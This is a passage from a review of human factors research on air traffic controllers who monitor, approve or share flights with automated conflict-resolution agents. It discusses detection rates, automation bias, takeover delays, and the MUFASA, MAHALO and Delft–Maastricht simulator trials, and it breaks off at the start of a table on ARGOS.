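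Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the effect on professionals. Crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator used a computerized procedure system to test the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of automation. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation handled the failure no worse and had better measured situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

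Wickens and colleagues raised five objections. The most important was that the automation had never failed. The valve was part of the plant, and the procedure system kept working while the crew dealt with it. They also argued that the awareness test asked operators which readings were important, which an experienced operator already knows, and not what their current values were. Eight crews in each order of conditions may have been too few to reveal a difference, and nobody had measured routine performance. Finally, the operators' own ratings suggested that more automation left them further out of the loop, but Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings little weight.

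In their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection and kept their skeptical conclusion. Part of the disagreement is about method. They had argued earlier that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers can't deduce how people will perform in a power plant from how they perform in a simple task.

The first objection seems decisive for air traffic control. The closest equivalent of the stuck valve is an aircraft that loses an engine while the AI is working properly, and the nuclear results are mildly encouraging about that case. They do not help when the AI issues a bad clearance, because the controller then has to doubt the system she has been relying on. But the skeptics have a good case against using the pooled laboratory results to predict how much worse a controller would do. The experiments with controllers, although few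 and old, deserve more weight than either side's evidence.

### Taking traffic back

A controller who has noticed a failure still has to manage the traffic. Endsley had earlier tested this kind of takeover in a laboratory, where people used an expert system to help with a navigation task. When the system failed, people with lower situation awareness took longer to make decisions. Those who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness. In air traffic control, this favors designs in which the controller keeps handling some of the flights, though a laboratory navigation task differs greatly from managing a sector with 17 aircraft.

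A regulator would most like to know how many seconds pass between an alert and the first safe clearance from a controller who has been monitoring a full sector. None of the experiments described here measured that. Willems and Truitt came closest. In their study, controllers took twice as long to find simple facts when they monitored traffic as when they directed it. Suppose a controller needs a dozen such facts before she can safely turn an aircraft, and each takes five seconds to find if she has been directing the traffic and ten if she has been monitoring it. She would then need two minutes instead of one, so doubling even a short search time can add a minute to a takeover. The five seconds and the dozen facts are assumptions, and an experienced controller may absorb several facts at a glance.

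Loss of skill would add to this delay, but the experiments could not detect it. Willems and Truitt's participants had worked traffic for an average of 11.7 of the previous 12 months, so their manual skills were intact, and they stopped directing aircraft for only half an hour at a time. A controller who had supervised an AI for three years would begin a takeover with less practice, so these experiments probably underestimate the delay. Reports from the pandemic suggest that skills may fade within months, but we can't use them to estimate how many seconds this would add.

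The National Research Council recommended in 1998 that researchers model how a system would recover from failures in dense traffic. It also wanted a simulation facility for studying how people respond to rare, unexpected events. For Levels 2B and 3A, researchers would need to use such a facility to follow the same controllers over months of supervising automation and test them without warning. They would need to measure how many aircraft the controllers can safely take back at once, as well as how fast they take back the first. The results could be used to limit the traffic that a center lets the AI handle, because controllers can't effectively override the AI in a sector that only the AI can manage.

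### How far the results transfer to licensed controllers

The participants in the studies by Endsley and Rodgers, Willems and Truitt, and Metzger and Parasuraman knew how to control traffic, and the Atlanta controllers watched sectors of the kind they were certified to work. These studies therefore avoid the common criticism that automation experiments use students. That criticism is fair for much laboratory work, including a 1979 FAA experiment in which 28 volunteers without controller experience watched a simulated radar display for two hours.

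The short sessions are a more serious limitation. The Atlanta re-creations lasted ten minutes and Willems and Truitt's scenarios half an hour. According to Willems and Truitt, attention in monitoring tasks usually declines only after a considerable time, such as two hours, though some researchers have found an earlier decline. The experiments therefore do not show whether Bainbridge's half-hour limit holds for a busy radar screen. If attention declines over a shift, a controller in her second hour of monitoring would do worse than the participants did.

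Failures were also far too frequent to represent normal work. The volunteers in 1979 had ten signals to detect every half hour. If an AI resolves ten conflicts an hour and errs in one of 1,000, an error occurs once in 100 hours of monitoring, 2,000 times less often than the signals in the experiment. Like faults planted in a test, such frequent signals keep people more alert than they would be in normal work.

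Other differences make the experiments underestimate how well controllers could monitor automation. The participants had no training as monitors, and some worked in an unfamiliar sector or with unfamiliar free-flight procedures. They also had no display of the automation's planned actions. A center introducing a Level 2B system could train its staff for months and highlight unusual clearances. Detection rates in a future control room could therefore be higher or lower than those measured. The comparisons between roles are more reliable because the same controllers worked in both, so a lack of practice with the sector would have affected both.

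### What an imperfect monitor is worth

A monitor who misses errors can still make traffic safer. Suppose an AI errs in one of 1,000 conflicts and the controller catches a share d of those errors, whatever the type. The rate of errors that get past both is then

(1 − d) / 1,000.

The following table applies the measured detection rates, on the generous assumption that the controller corrects every error she notices.

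| Source of the detection rate | d | Errors that get past both |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2001 free-flight experiment, heavy traffic | 0.35 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 2001 free-flight experiment, moderate traffic | 0.85 | 1 in 6,800 |
| Endsley and Rodgers | 0.86 | 1 in 7,200 |

With Endsley and Rodgers' figure, the controller prevents 86 of every 100 errors, which makes the controller and the AI together seven times as safe as the AI alone. The figure is uncertain because it rests on 112 interruptions with 20 controllers. The spread of the answers gives a rough 95% range of 80% to 92%, but the true range is wider because the same people and the same traffic appear repeatedly. At 80%, one error in 5,000 conflicts gets past both the AI and the controller, and at 92%, one in 12,500.

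The controller may not correct every error she notices. If she corrects only 80% of them, the share of errors prevented falls from 86% to 69%, and about one error gets through per 3,200 conflicts.

The controller may also override correct decisions. Suppose she cancels 1% of the AI's correct resolutions, and one in 20 of those cancellations creates a conflict that nobody resolves. This adds about 0.5 failures per 1,000 conflicts, raising the total from 0.14 to 0.64 even if she corrects every error she notices. There are still fewer failures than with the AI alone, but most of the benefit of having her monitor it is lost. If she cancelled slightly more than 1.7% of correct resolutions, she would do more harm than good.

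The formula also assumes that a controller detects the conflicts the AI got wrong as often as she detects conflicts in general. This is probably false, because some situations are hard for both. A wrong altitude from the radar misleads the controller as well as the software, and a thunderstorm can make flight paths hard for both to predict.

Suppose 90% of conflicts are easy and the controller catches 95% of errors in them, while 10% are hard and she catches only 7%. Her average over all conflicts is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.07 = 0.862, the same as Endsley and Rodgers' measured rate. The AI still errs in one of 1,000 conflicts overall, but the share of its errors that fall in the hard group changes.

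| Share of AI errors in hard conflicts | Share the controller catches | Errors that get past both |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no connection) | 86% | 1 in 7,200 |
| 50% | 51% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 80% | 25% | 1 in 1,300 |

In the last row, the controller's general ability is unchanged, but she now catches a quarter of the AI's errors instead of six-sevenths. The rate at which both fail equals the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance between those rates, which the simple formula leaves out. The formula would overestimate the residual risk only if the controller were especially good at the conflicts where the AI is most likely to fail. This is possible for some errors, because a controller may know from experience that a certain airline's crews climb slowly, or hear from a pilot's voice that something is wrong on board. A developer could strengthen this advantage by giving her information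 that the AI does not use.

Catching a quarter of the errors still helps if the controller rarely interferes with correct decisions. If she also cancels 1% of correct resolutions, with the consequences assumed above, the total in the last row rises to 1.25 failures per 1,000 conflicts, which is worse than if she never intervened. The same controller can therefore make the system safer or less safe, depending on which errors the AI makes.

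Improving the AI may further reduce the share of its errors that the controller catches, because developers are likely to find and remove the easy errors first. If they removed all the easy errors in the last row, the AI's error rate would fall by 20%, from 1 to 0.8 per 1,000. But the controller was already catching nearly all of those, so the rate of uncaught errors would fall by only about 1%, from 0.754 to 0.744 per 1,000. She would then catch only 7% of the remaining errors. A detection rate measured with an early version of the AI would therefore greatly overstate her value as a backup for the later one.

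Developers should therefore test controllers on errors that the AI has made in large numbers of simulated conflicts, and repeat the test after each major update. Faults invented by the test team would tend to be easy to imagine and therefore easy to spot. The test should mix the real errors with many correct but unusual clearances, to also measure how often controllers cancel correct ones.

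## Experiments on controllers who approve AI advice

At Level 1B, a proposal that the controller overlooks has no effect on the traffic, so approving clearances is easier than monitoring them. But a controller who accepts sound advice a hundred times a day may stop judging it, and the approval step would then delay clearances without checking them. Researchers have often measured how many proposals controllers refuse, but seldom how many bad proposals they refuse.

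### Omission and commission errors

Automation bias leads to errors of omission, when people miss problems the tool does not flag, and errors of commission, when they follow its advice even though it is wrong. For a controller who approves clearances, the danger is mostly commission, because a faulty clearance reaches an aircraft only if she accepts it. Omission still matters when two aircraft are in conflict and the tool proposes nothing.

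Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had people perform a simulated flight task with or without a computer that monitored the system and recommended decisions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the people who had it performed worse than those who did not. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, and those with the computer had a far lower response rate than those who relied on flight instruments alone. Students lack a professional's habit of cross-checking, so the gap may be smaller among controllers.

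Professionals can also rely too much on automation. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with computerized cockpits. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who felt accountable, whether or not the experiment had made them so, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this correlation after the experiment, and careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing confirming evidence that had not been there. A controller's sincere account of why she accepted a clearance is therefore weak evidence that she checked it.

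Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events the automation did not flag (omission errors) and to follow its wrong directives (commission errors). A planning controller beside the tactical controller may therefore not provide a second check unless procedures make each of them judge the proposal separately. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, so making overseers aware of the bias, as Article 14 of the AI Act requires, may help a controller who approves clearances more than one who monitors them.

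### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

In MUFASA, a project in the SESAR program, Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst tested whether controllers would accept a machine that solved conflicts exactly as they did. They called this match between human and machine strategies "strategic conformance". *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes the study in full.

Sixteen controllers from the Shannon center in Ireland first resolved conflicts by hand in two-minute scenarios, each with one planned conflict between two aircraft. The researchers rotated the traffic and renamed the exit points so that nobody would recognize repeated scenarios. Two weeks later, the same controllers worked the same traffic with what they believed was an automated adviser, though no algorithm produced the advice. Half of it replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half replayed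 a colleague's different but safe one. The controllers could accept each proposal or reject it and find another solution. They reported afterward that they had not recognized their own solutions.

| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Share accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Response time when accepting | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
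| Response time when rejecting | 6.0 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

The controllers clearly preferred their own solutions but still rejected 64 of 256, or one in four. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* project page lists 61 rejections.

This could reflect prejudice against machines or a dislike of advice from anyone. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, by Westin, Borst and Hilburn, reports a follow-up with 14 Swedish controllers and trainees. The researchers told five experienced controllers that some advice came from a colleague and some from automation. These five accepted 19 of 20 proposals, so the label can hardly have affected their decisions, but they rated the supposedly human advice as slightly safer even though the solutions were identical.

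Inconsistency is a better explanation. All 14 participants solved the same conflict four times by hand. Ten were consistent every time by at least one definition, but often only in their general plan. A controller might always send one aircraft behind the other, but use a left turn one time and a right turn the next. If so, a replay of one particular turn would sometimes look to the controller like someone else's idea.

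The "professional controllers" in the Shannon group averaged only 2.5 years of experience. Three were still finishing their training, and one worked in a tower. They could change an aircraft's heading or speed but not its level, although a level change is a controller's usual alternative to a turn.

### Rejecting sound advice and catching bad advice

MUFASA is good evidence that controllers do not approve whatever a computer suggests. They rejected 175 of 512 proposals (34%) and took about two seconds longer to reject than to accept, as one would expect if they were weighing alternatives. However, the researchers had told them that every proposal would resolve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way, and had encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred. Because all the advice was safe, the experiment measured how often controllers rejected sound advice and did not test whether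 they would catch bad advice.

When a tool is reliable, its overall rejection rate barely depends on whether controllers catch its bad advice. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is faulty and a controller rejects 34% of the sound ones. Her overall rejection rate is 34.1% if she also rejects every faulty proposal and 34.0% if she accepts every faulty proposal. A center therefore cannot use frequent rejections as proof of effective oversight.

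Like cancelling a monitored system's correct clearances, rejecting sound advice has a cost, because the controller's replacement may be wrong. Let p be the AI's error rate and q the error rate of her replacements. If she rejects a share h of faulty proposals and a share r of sound ones, faulty clearances go out at a rate of about

(1 − h)p + rq.

This is lower than p, the rate without her, only if q/p is less than h/r. If r is 34% and her catch rate h is 90%, she improves safety as long as her own clearances are less than about 2.6 times as likely to be faulty as the AI's. If she rejects good and bad advice equally often, she improves safety only if she is more reliable than the AI. As the AI improves, rejecting advice for reasons of style becomes harder to justify on safety grounds, although it may still keep her skills in use.

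The five experienced Swedish controllers took the opposite approach. Some accepted advice they disagreed with, and one explained that they "had no reason to distrust" the suggestions. Their trust was justified because this experiment also contained only safe advice. But a controller who needs a reason for distrust before looking closely will accept the first faulty proposal that looks ordinary. The 95% acceptance rate comes from only 20 responses, too few to show what is typical. Still, acceptance of similar advice from the same research team ranged from 57% to 95%, so it depends heavily on the people and the setting.

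To measure how often people catch bad advice, researchers have to include some. *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* does this with a simple task. Its 24 participants each made 2,400 decisions about whether two aircraft would come too close, either unaided or with advice that was right 90% of the time. The paper explains the results with a mathematical model in which people hold back a response instead of just adopting the advice, and so gain accuracy with limited misuse. This suggests that approval need not become automatic, but advice that is wrong 10% of the time keeps people more alert than a more reliable tool would.

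### Time pressure and the price of checking

The Shannon controllers accepted 57.0% of proposals in simple traffic and 74.6% in complex traffic. They also responded slightly faster in complex traffic (5.1 seconds against 5.7), though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Westin suggests that under time pressure they stopped evaluating the proposals too early.

A more favorable interpretation is that busy controllers sensibly give up a slightly better route to save time for the next conflict. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, observe that in time-critical situations a controller generally prefers any workable solution and may not want to spend mental effort understanding it. Both explanations fit the data, because the extra proposals controllers accepted were all safe. They differ only when advice is faulty, because a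 controller who drops her preferences but still checks separation would catch the fault, while one who stops evaluating would not.

At the overall average response time of about 5.4 seconds, a controller would need 36% of her time to respond to 240 proposals an hour, a pace that would be impossible if each check took 20 seconds. The simulator helped by selecting the aircraft and coloring the headings that would lead to a conflict. Trainees in the Swedish follow-up took much longer, with median times of 10 to 13 seconds for advice that did not match their own style. All of these times run until a button press, so they are upper limits on how long a controller spent judging the proposal.

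High reliability makes each check seem less worthwhile. If a proper check takes 20 seconds and one proposal in ten is faulty, a controller finds a fault about every three minutes of checking. If one in 1,000 is faulty, finding one takes more than five and a half hours of checking, even if she never misses a fault. Management would probably have bought the tool to save her thinking time, but if checking a proposal takes as long as solving the conflict herself, it saves none unless she skips some checks.

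How well a controller checks a tool's advice may depend on whether she or the tool reaches a solution first. The FAA tested a tool that proposed a solution once the controller had started to enter a clearance. Hah, Willems and colleagues (2013), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain*, report that 12 certified controllers resolved potential conflicts quickly with it and mostly rated it favorably, though it did not change their workload. They also describe a controller working around a recommended altitude that broke a familiar rule because it was wrong for the aircraft's direction of flight. This shows that a controller can catch such an error, but one example cannot establish how often controllers do.

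A controller using the FAA's tool already had a clearance in mind, so she could compare the advice with it. Cocchioni and colleagues instead recommend giving the advice before the controller has decided what to do. That should save her work and make her more willing to accept the advice, but it leaves her without a solution of her own that could alert her to a mistake. A center that wants approval to work as a safeguard might withhold the advice for a sample of conflicts until the controller has chosen her own solution, though this would be slower.

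### Advice that matches the controller

Controllers would reject less advice over style if the tool learned each controller's style. MAHALO, another SESAR project, built such a system and also varied how much it explained. Westin, Borst and colleagues tested it with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analyzed data from 32 (*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*). Those in Italy had an average of 21 years of experience, and those in Sweden had 16.5.

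Each controller resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, the controllers supervised an agent that handled routine tasks and proposed a turn for each conflict. The proposal followed the controller's own preferences, the group's average preferences, or an optimized model that ignored both. The display showed the proposed heading alone, with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or with both the diagram and a written explanation. Every controller worked with all nine combinations of proposal type and display in two traffic scenarios. They could accept or change the proposal, and in Sweden they could also reject it.

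Controllers favored the personal advice in many cases but not all, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. In one Italian scenario, controllers agreed most with the optimized advice and altered its planned separation by 0.54 nautical miles on average, compared with 1.62 for the personal advice. In one Swedish scenario, controllers agreed least with the optimized advice.

The optimized model behaved differently in the two countries, which probably explains much of this. In Italy it aimed to keep the aircraft about 7 miles apart and gave advice early, while in Sweden it aimed for more than 10 miles and gave advice late. Controllers generally responded better when the planned distance was close to the one they preferred. The personal models were also rough, because the researchers had too little data to train one for each controller and instead built them by hand from patterns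 in six solutions to each conflict. MAHALO is therefore better evidence that controllers care about separation margins than that a machine can learn an individual's style.

A tool that imitates a controller well could weaken her review as a safeguard. Westin warns that personalized systems can influence acceptance and trust regardless of how well they perform. Such a tool would also tend to copy her mistakes. If she underestimates how fast one type of aircraft climbs, the tool may learn to do the same, and its faulty proposal will look right to her. A tool that used an independent method would annoy her more often, but its proposals would be more likely to differ from her judgment when she is wrong.

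Personalization can be useful when it adjusts margins rather than conflict detection. A controller could set the tool to plan for 8 miles between aircraft instead of 6, as long as a separate calculation checks that they will stay apart. She would then reject fewer sound proposals over taste, and her remaining disagreements with the tool would be more informative.

### Whether explanations improve judgment

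MAHALO's explanations had no significant overall effect, and where they seemed to matter, they often lowered acceptance. The diagram and text showed the planned distance between the aircraft, so controllers could compare it with the distance they preferred. In one Italian scenario with the full explanation, controllers whose preference was close to the optimized advice typically left the planned distance unchanged, while the others typically changed it by 2.57 miles. Westin and colleagues ran many such comparisons on groups of only seven to nine people, so some of the differences may be due to chance. But they sensibly conclude that an explanation should help controllers decide whether advice suits the situation, which will sometimes mean accepting less of it.

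Cocchioni and colleagues conclude instead from the same trials that "transparency is not required" as long as the system is doing the right thing. This is true of getting controllers to accept advice, but it doesn't help with oversight, because the controller is there to check whether the system is doing the right thing, and her approval would be unnecessary if she could assume it was.

*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) reports a French trial with a more favorable result for explanations. The trial compared conflict advice with and without a heat map, a colored overlay that explains the proposed solution, among 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. Brain recordings indicated a lower mental workload with the heat map, and both groups were more willing to use the AI. Their willingness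 doesn't show whether the lower workload freed attention for checking the advice or the picture made checking feel unnecessary, and either could be true.

*Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier investigations in which other controllers preferred advice without explanations. Fennedy and colleagues asked eight licensed controllers from four countries when they would want an explanation. All eight wanted one for writing reports, and seven wanted one for justifying a decision to a supervisor. They were less likely to want one when the advice matched their own assessment.

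That preference saves time, but a controller who agrees with faulty advice will not ask for the explanation that might expose the fault, and commission errors are most likely when faulty advice looks right. Explanations on request therefore help mainly when she already disagrees with the advice. To help her catch errors she has not noticed, the tool would have to point out weaknesses unprompted, for example that its solution relies on a doubtful altitude reading.

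*Ecological Interface Design for Fault Diagnosis of Automated Advice in ATC* summarizes a 2017 experiment by Borst and colleagues in which automated advice sometimes relied on faulty sensor data. The researchers added explicit links between the radar picture and a diagram of the available solutions, which significantly improved the detection and diagnosis of faults in complex traffic. Unlike a heat map of the tool's reasoning, the links let people compare the advice with the evidence behind it. According to *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers who watched AI agents also wanted more than visible reasoning, and their trust depended on whether the agents' actions made sense in live operations.

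### When silence lets the AI act

At Level 2B, the AI can act without the controller's approval. MUFASA included a test of this. In half of the trials, a proposal took effect only if the controller accepted it within 15 seconds. In the other half, it took effect after 15 seconds unless the controller vetoed it. Westin, Hilburn and Borst found no difference between the two conditions and combined the results.

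The default hardly ever applied, because controllers usually answered within five or six seconds and seldom let the time run out. Westin acknowledges that the two conditions looked identical until a proposal expired. Each scenario had one planned conflict, and a tone and a dialog box announced the advice. The experiment shows that people who attend to every proposal judge it similarly under either rule. It doesn't show that the default is unimportant, because the rules have different consequences only when the controller is occupied elsewhere.

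Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is faulty and the controller catches 80% of the faulty ones she looks at. The following table leaves out sound proposals that she rejects.

| Share of proposals she does not reach in time | Faulty clearances per 1,000 conflicts, approval required | Faulty clearances per 1,000 conflicts, veto only | Conflicts still waiting for her, approval required |
|---|---|---|---|
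| 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 200 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.60 | 500 |

When the controller misses half of the proposals, the veto rule lets through six times as many faulty clearances as the approval rule. But the approval rule leaves 500 conflicts unresolved until she gets to them, which could be far more dangerous than an average of half a faulty clearance. A veto is therefore the better default if the AI is reliable and the traffic is too heavy for her to keep up, although she then contributes least to safety at those times. The approval rule is safer only if the center also limits traffic to what she can judge.

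MUFASA's veto condition also gave controllers more warning than Level 2B requires. It announced each clearance and held it for 15 seconds, while a 2B system may send a clearance at once and show it afterward. The controller then has to decide whether to disturb a plan already in progress. Dekker and Woods called this kind of decision a dilemma in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. In their experiment, practitioners worked through a future system that would have controllers manage only the exceptions. A controller who steps in early may undo a sound solution she doesn't yet understand, but if she waits for proof that something is wrong, she may have too little time to correct it.

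The disagreements over style carry over to Level 2B. A controller who rejects 43% of a colleague's safe solutions, as the Shannon group did, will see many clearances at 2B that she would not have chosen. Reversing them all would create extra work and new risks, so she has to learn to leave most of them alone. But an odd-looking clearance is one of the few signs of an AI error, and getting used to harmless ones may make her slower to react to a dangerous one.

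*Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes controllers who supervise an agent and controllers who accept or reject its recommendations. It concludes that both roles depend on the controller's ability to judge whether an action is appropriate. It also argues that the interface should help controllers adjust their trust in real time instead of leaving this entirely to them.

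## The Delft and Maastricht trial of sharing flights with automation

Researchers at TU Delft and EUROCONTROL's Maastricht center tested an arrangement in which a controller and an automated agent each direct their own aircraft in the same airspace. By contrast, controllers who approve advice or supervise an agent spend their time judging decisions they did not make. Six Maastricht controllers tried the shared arrangement in a simulator and chose which flights to delegate.

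### Splitting flights instead of tasks

*Flight-Based Control Allocation* argues that the usual way of adding automation turns the controller into a checker of the software's output. Developers automate one task at a time for all flights, starting with conflict detection and then choosing and executing solutions, so the human and the software work in series on the same aircraft. The paper compares this to on-the-job training, where an experienced controller sits beside a student and watches every action.

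If the controller delegates whole flights instead, the automation does everything for those flights while she does everything for the others, so she keeps practising the complete job. The idea comes from flight-centric control, in which several controllers share a large airspace and each looks after particular flights all the way through it.

The trial is also part of de Rooij's doctoral thesis, *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (2025), which connects it to the "cliff-edge" principle of Young and Stanton. They argue that designers should not automate a function until the software can manage without human help, because partial automation causes most of the problems. Designers can automate sooner if they restrict the automation to easy cases, just as driverless taxis operate only in certain areas.

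Aircraft directed by the controller and aircraft directed by the automation share the same airspace, so one of each can come into conflict. Whoever resolves this mixed conflict needs to know what the other aircraft is about to do.

### The simulator and the agent

The six volunteers had 15 years of experience on average. They worked two combined sectors over the Netherlands and Germany for 90 minutes, on a display that imitated their own. The researchers took the traffic from an ordinary day in February 2020, with 104 flights, 67 of which entered and left at the same level. On average, 21 flights were present at once, and a Maastricht controller normally handles 20 to 25 in an airspace of that size. The simulation had no wind or radio, and the simulated pilots obeyed every data-link clearance immediately.

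The agent followed fixed rules. It kept its own flights apart by changing their flight levels, and it could not turn an aircraft or give it a shortcut. It left all conflicts between its flights and the controller's to the controller, because it had no access to the controller's plans. The flight labels showed the clearances the agent had issued but not what it would do next.

Each approaching flight appeared in green or blue to suggest whether the controller or the agent should take it. The controllers could ignore the suggestion, and could delegate a flight or take it back at any time. Each controller's suggestions followed a different rule, which the researchers did not disclose.

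| Controller | Flights suggested for automation | Flight time delegated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Those changing level by more than 2,000 feet | 77% |
| 2 | Those changing level by 2,000 feet or less | 85% |
| 3 | Those entering in the Jever sector | 60% |
| 4 | Those entering in the Delta sector | 88% |
| 5 | None | 80% |
| 6 | All | 77% |

Controllers 5 and 6 received opposite suggestions and ended up three percentage points apart. Only controller 3 tried to follow the suggestions, after noticing that the agent was running a whole sector. This controller said that a single manual flight among automated ones was hard to handle.

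### Why flights changed hands

About 45% of flights switched between the controller and the automated agent at least once after the controller had accepted them, and 43% of those spent less than a minute under manual control. Controllers often took a flight, gave it a shortcut and handed it back. They said they would have delegated more if the agent could have given shortcuts itself. Some also took flights back just before a descent because they could not see where the agent would start it.

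The reasons controllers gave most often for keeping a flight were the traffic around it and the type of flight. One controller kept a slow Beluga freighter throughout because it was flying just above airspace that Maastricht does not control, and traffic from below might have disturbed it. The Beluga never changed level, so a rule based on level changes would have classed it as routine.

Deciding whether to keep a flight is a form of final authority that controllers can easily use. The controller decides when the flight enters the sector, before anything has gone wrong, whereas a controller who overrides a bad clearance may have a minute or two. However, the early decision only settles who should direct the flight. If the flight takes 15 minutes to cross the sector, that decision cannot correct an error the automation makes ten minutes after entry. The trial did not test whether controllers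 would catch such an error, because the researchers had programmed the agent to be faultless.

The controllers directed 23% of the flight time but issued 51% of the clearances. For each minute of flight, a manually controlled aircraft therefore received about three and a half times as many clearances as an automated one. This may be why the controllers' workload ratings, given every three minutes, showed no significant link to the share of flights they had delegated. The controllers felt that the agent had reduced their workload overall, but the trial included no fully manual run for comparison, and traffic was light given that the controllers had no radio calls to make.

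Acceptance grew with practice. Most of the controllers trusted automation in general beforehand, but after ten minutes of training they had very little trust in this agent. By the end of the run their trust had largely recovered, and most found the agent somewhat useful, mainly because they had seen it perform well. The agent made no mistakes, so the trial can't show whether errors would have lowered their trust soon enough. Only one of the six regarded the collaboration as teamwork. After an hour with nearly everything automated, the same controller began redirecting flights by hand and called it a test of the automation, though the researchers suspected boredom.

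### Mixed conflicts

All six controllers knew they were still responsible for the automated flights but reported paying less attention to them, much as they would to aircraft they had already passed to the next sector. The finding is credible even with six people, because if only 60% of controllers behaved that way, the chance that all six in a random sample would do so is 0.6⁶, or less than 5%. These six were volunteers from one center, so the calculation applies at most to colleagues like them.

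A short-term conflict alert for a mixed conflict took one controller by surprise. He said he had missed the automated aircraft because it came out of "a sea of blue aircraft". The controllers avoided all other mixed conflicts in time. The researchers published no count of losses of separation, so this alert is the trial's only direct measure of safety. The six 90-minute runs total nine hours. If alerts occur at random, one alert in that time is compatible with a true rate anywhere between one in 1.6 hours and one in 350 hours. A trial with six participants can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. This trial also can't show which allocation rule works best, because only one controller used each rule.

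A simple model shows what share of the controller's conflicts could be mixed. Suppose the agent directs a share *a* of the flights and any two flights are equally likely to conflict. The agent resolves only conflicts between two of its own flights, which are *a*² of the total. The controller has to resolve the other 1 − *a*², of which a share 2*a*/(1 + *a*) is mixed.

| Flights automated | Conflicts left to the controller | Share of those that are mixed |
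|---|---|---|
| 25% | 94% | 40% |
| 50% | 75% | 67% |
| 77% | 41% | 87% |
| 90% | 19% | 95% |

Delegating more flights leaves the controller fewer conflicts, but nearly all of them involve an aircraft she is not directing and may hardly have looked at. The six controllers chose to delegate 77% of flights on average. At that share, almost nine in ten of her conflicts would involve a delegated flight. The model overstates this proportion because controllers tend to delegate flights with little traffic around them, but it shows that the choice of flights matters as much as their number.

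Another option, which *Flight-Based Control Allocation* recommends, is to give the agent the authority to resolve mixed conflicts itself. According to the paper, the two sides might then keep reacting to each other's moves. The crews that collided at Überlingen were following two uncoordinated solutions. A better remedy is to put flights that are likely to interact under the same side's control from the start, which requires a way to predict interactions.

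### Fourteen controllers who could not take flights back

In a later experiment, de Rooij asked 15 Maastricht controllers to rate how complex individual flights were on radar snapshots. They largely agreed on which other aircraft made a flight complex. These were often aircraft that overlapped with the flight in altitude and came within 10 miles of it. This suggests that a center could use one allocation rule for all controllers, even though they resolve conflicts in very different ways.

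The final experiment tested such a rule with 14 controllers in the busy airspace over Belgium and Luxembourg. Each worked the same 25 minutes of traffic twice, with about half of the flights automated. In one run, the agent took flights with small level changes and those to and from Amsterdam. In the other, the researchers used a simulation to predict which flights would come close to each other, and assigned those flights together to either the controller or the agent. The agent could now give shortcuts, and it flagged mixed conflicts up to eight minutes before a loss of separation. But the controllers could not choose the allocation or take a flight back, so they had to resolve every mixed conflict by moving their own aircraft.

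Eight of the 14 controllers received a short-term conflict alert, all in the run with the simpler rule. This happened mainly because the agent left flights bound for Amsterdam too high for too long, in the way of a westbound flight that the controller was directing. The center's agreement with its neighbor required those flights to reach the agreed level 10 miles before the boundary point, but nobody had programmed this into the agent. The six controllers without an alert had steered flights around the area.

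De Rooij concludes that the automation should account for such agreements, which would have prevented most of these conflicts. The episode is also a good argument for final authority. The controllers knew the procedure, which was not built into the agent, and the simplest solution was to descend the inbound flight earlier. Several wanted to prompt the agent to do this. Without authority over the inbound flight, they had to use a worse solution, and more than half did so late.

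The rule based on interactions produced no alerts. Nine of the 14 controllers preferred it and two preferred the simpler rule. With the interaction rule, controllers used the tool that predicts the distance between two aircraft less often on mixed pairs and more often on pairs of their own flights. The two runs hardly differed in total distance flown. Controllers reported a significantly lower workload with the interaction rule only in the last five minutes, when the simpler rule happened to give them many more flights.

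Eye tracking confirmed what the first six controllers had said about their attention. The 14 controllers looked less at automated flights than at their own, and the interaction rule appeared to separate the two groups of flights further. De Rooij treats this separation as a sign that human and machine were working in parallel, which is reasonable as long as the agent works properly. One fault during the trial suggests the risk when it does not. An automated flight failed to carry out a climb, and a yellow warning appeared in its label. Most of the controllers seemed surprised and did not immediately know whether the agent, the pilot or the simulator had caused the problem. This was an informal observation, since nobody had planned the fault or measured the response.

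### ARGOS and its status in 2026

The Delft experiments tested an approach that Maastricht had already adopted for ARGOS, its program to automate routine flights. According to Hendrickx in *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, a center can either automate more and more functions for all traffic or fully automate a limited part of the traffic early on and gradually enlarge that part. Maastricht chose the second option for basic traffic, while planning decision support for complex situations.

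De Rooij describes three modes of operation. The last column of this table applies EASA's definitions to them.

| Mode | ARGOS | Controller | Closest EASA level |
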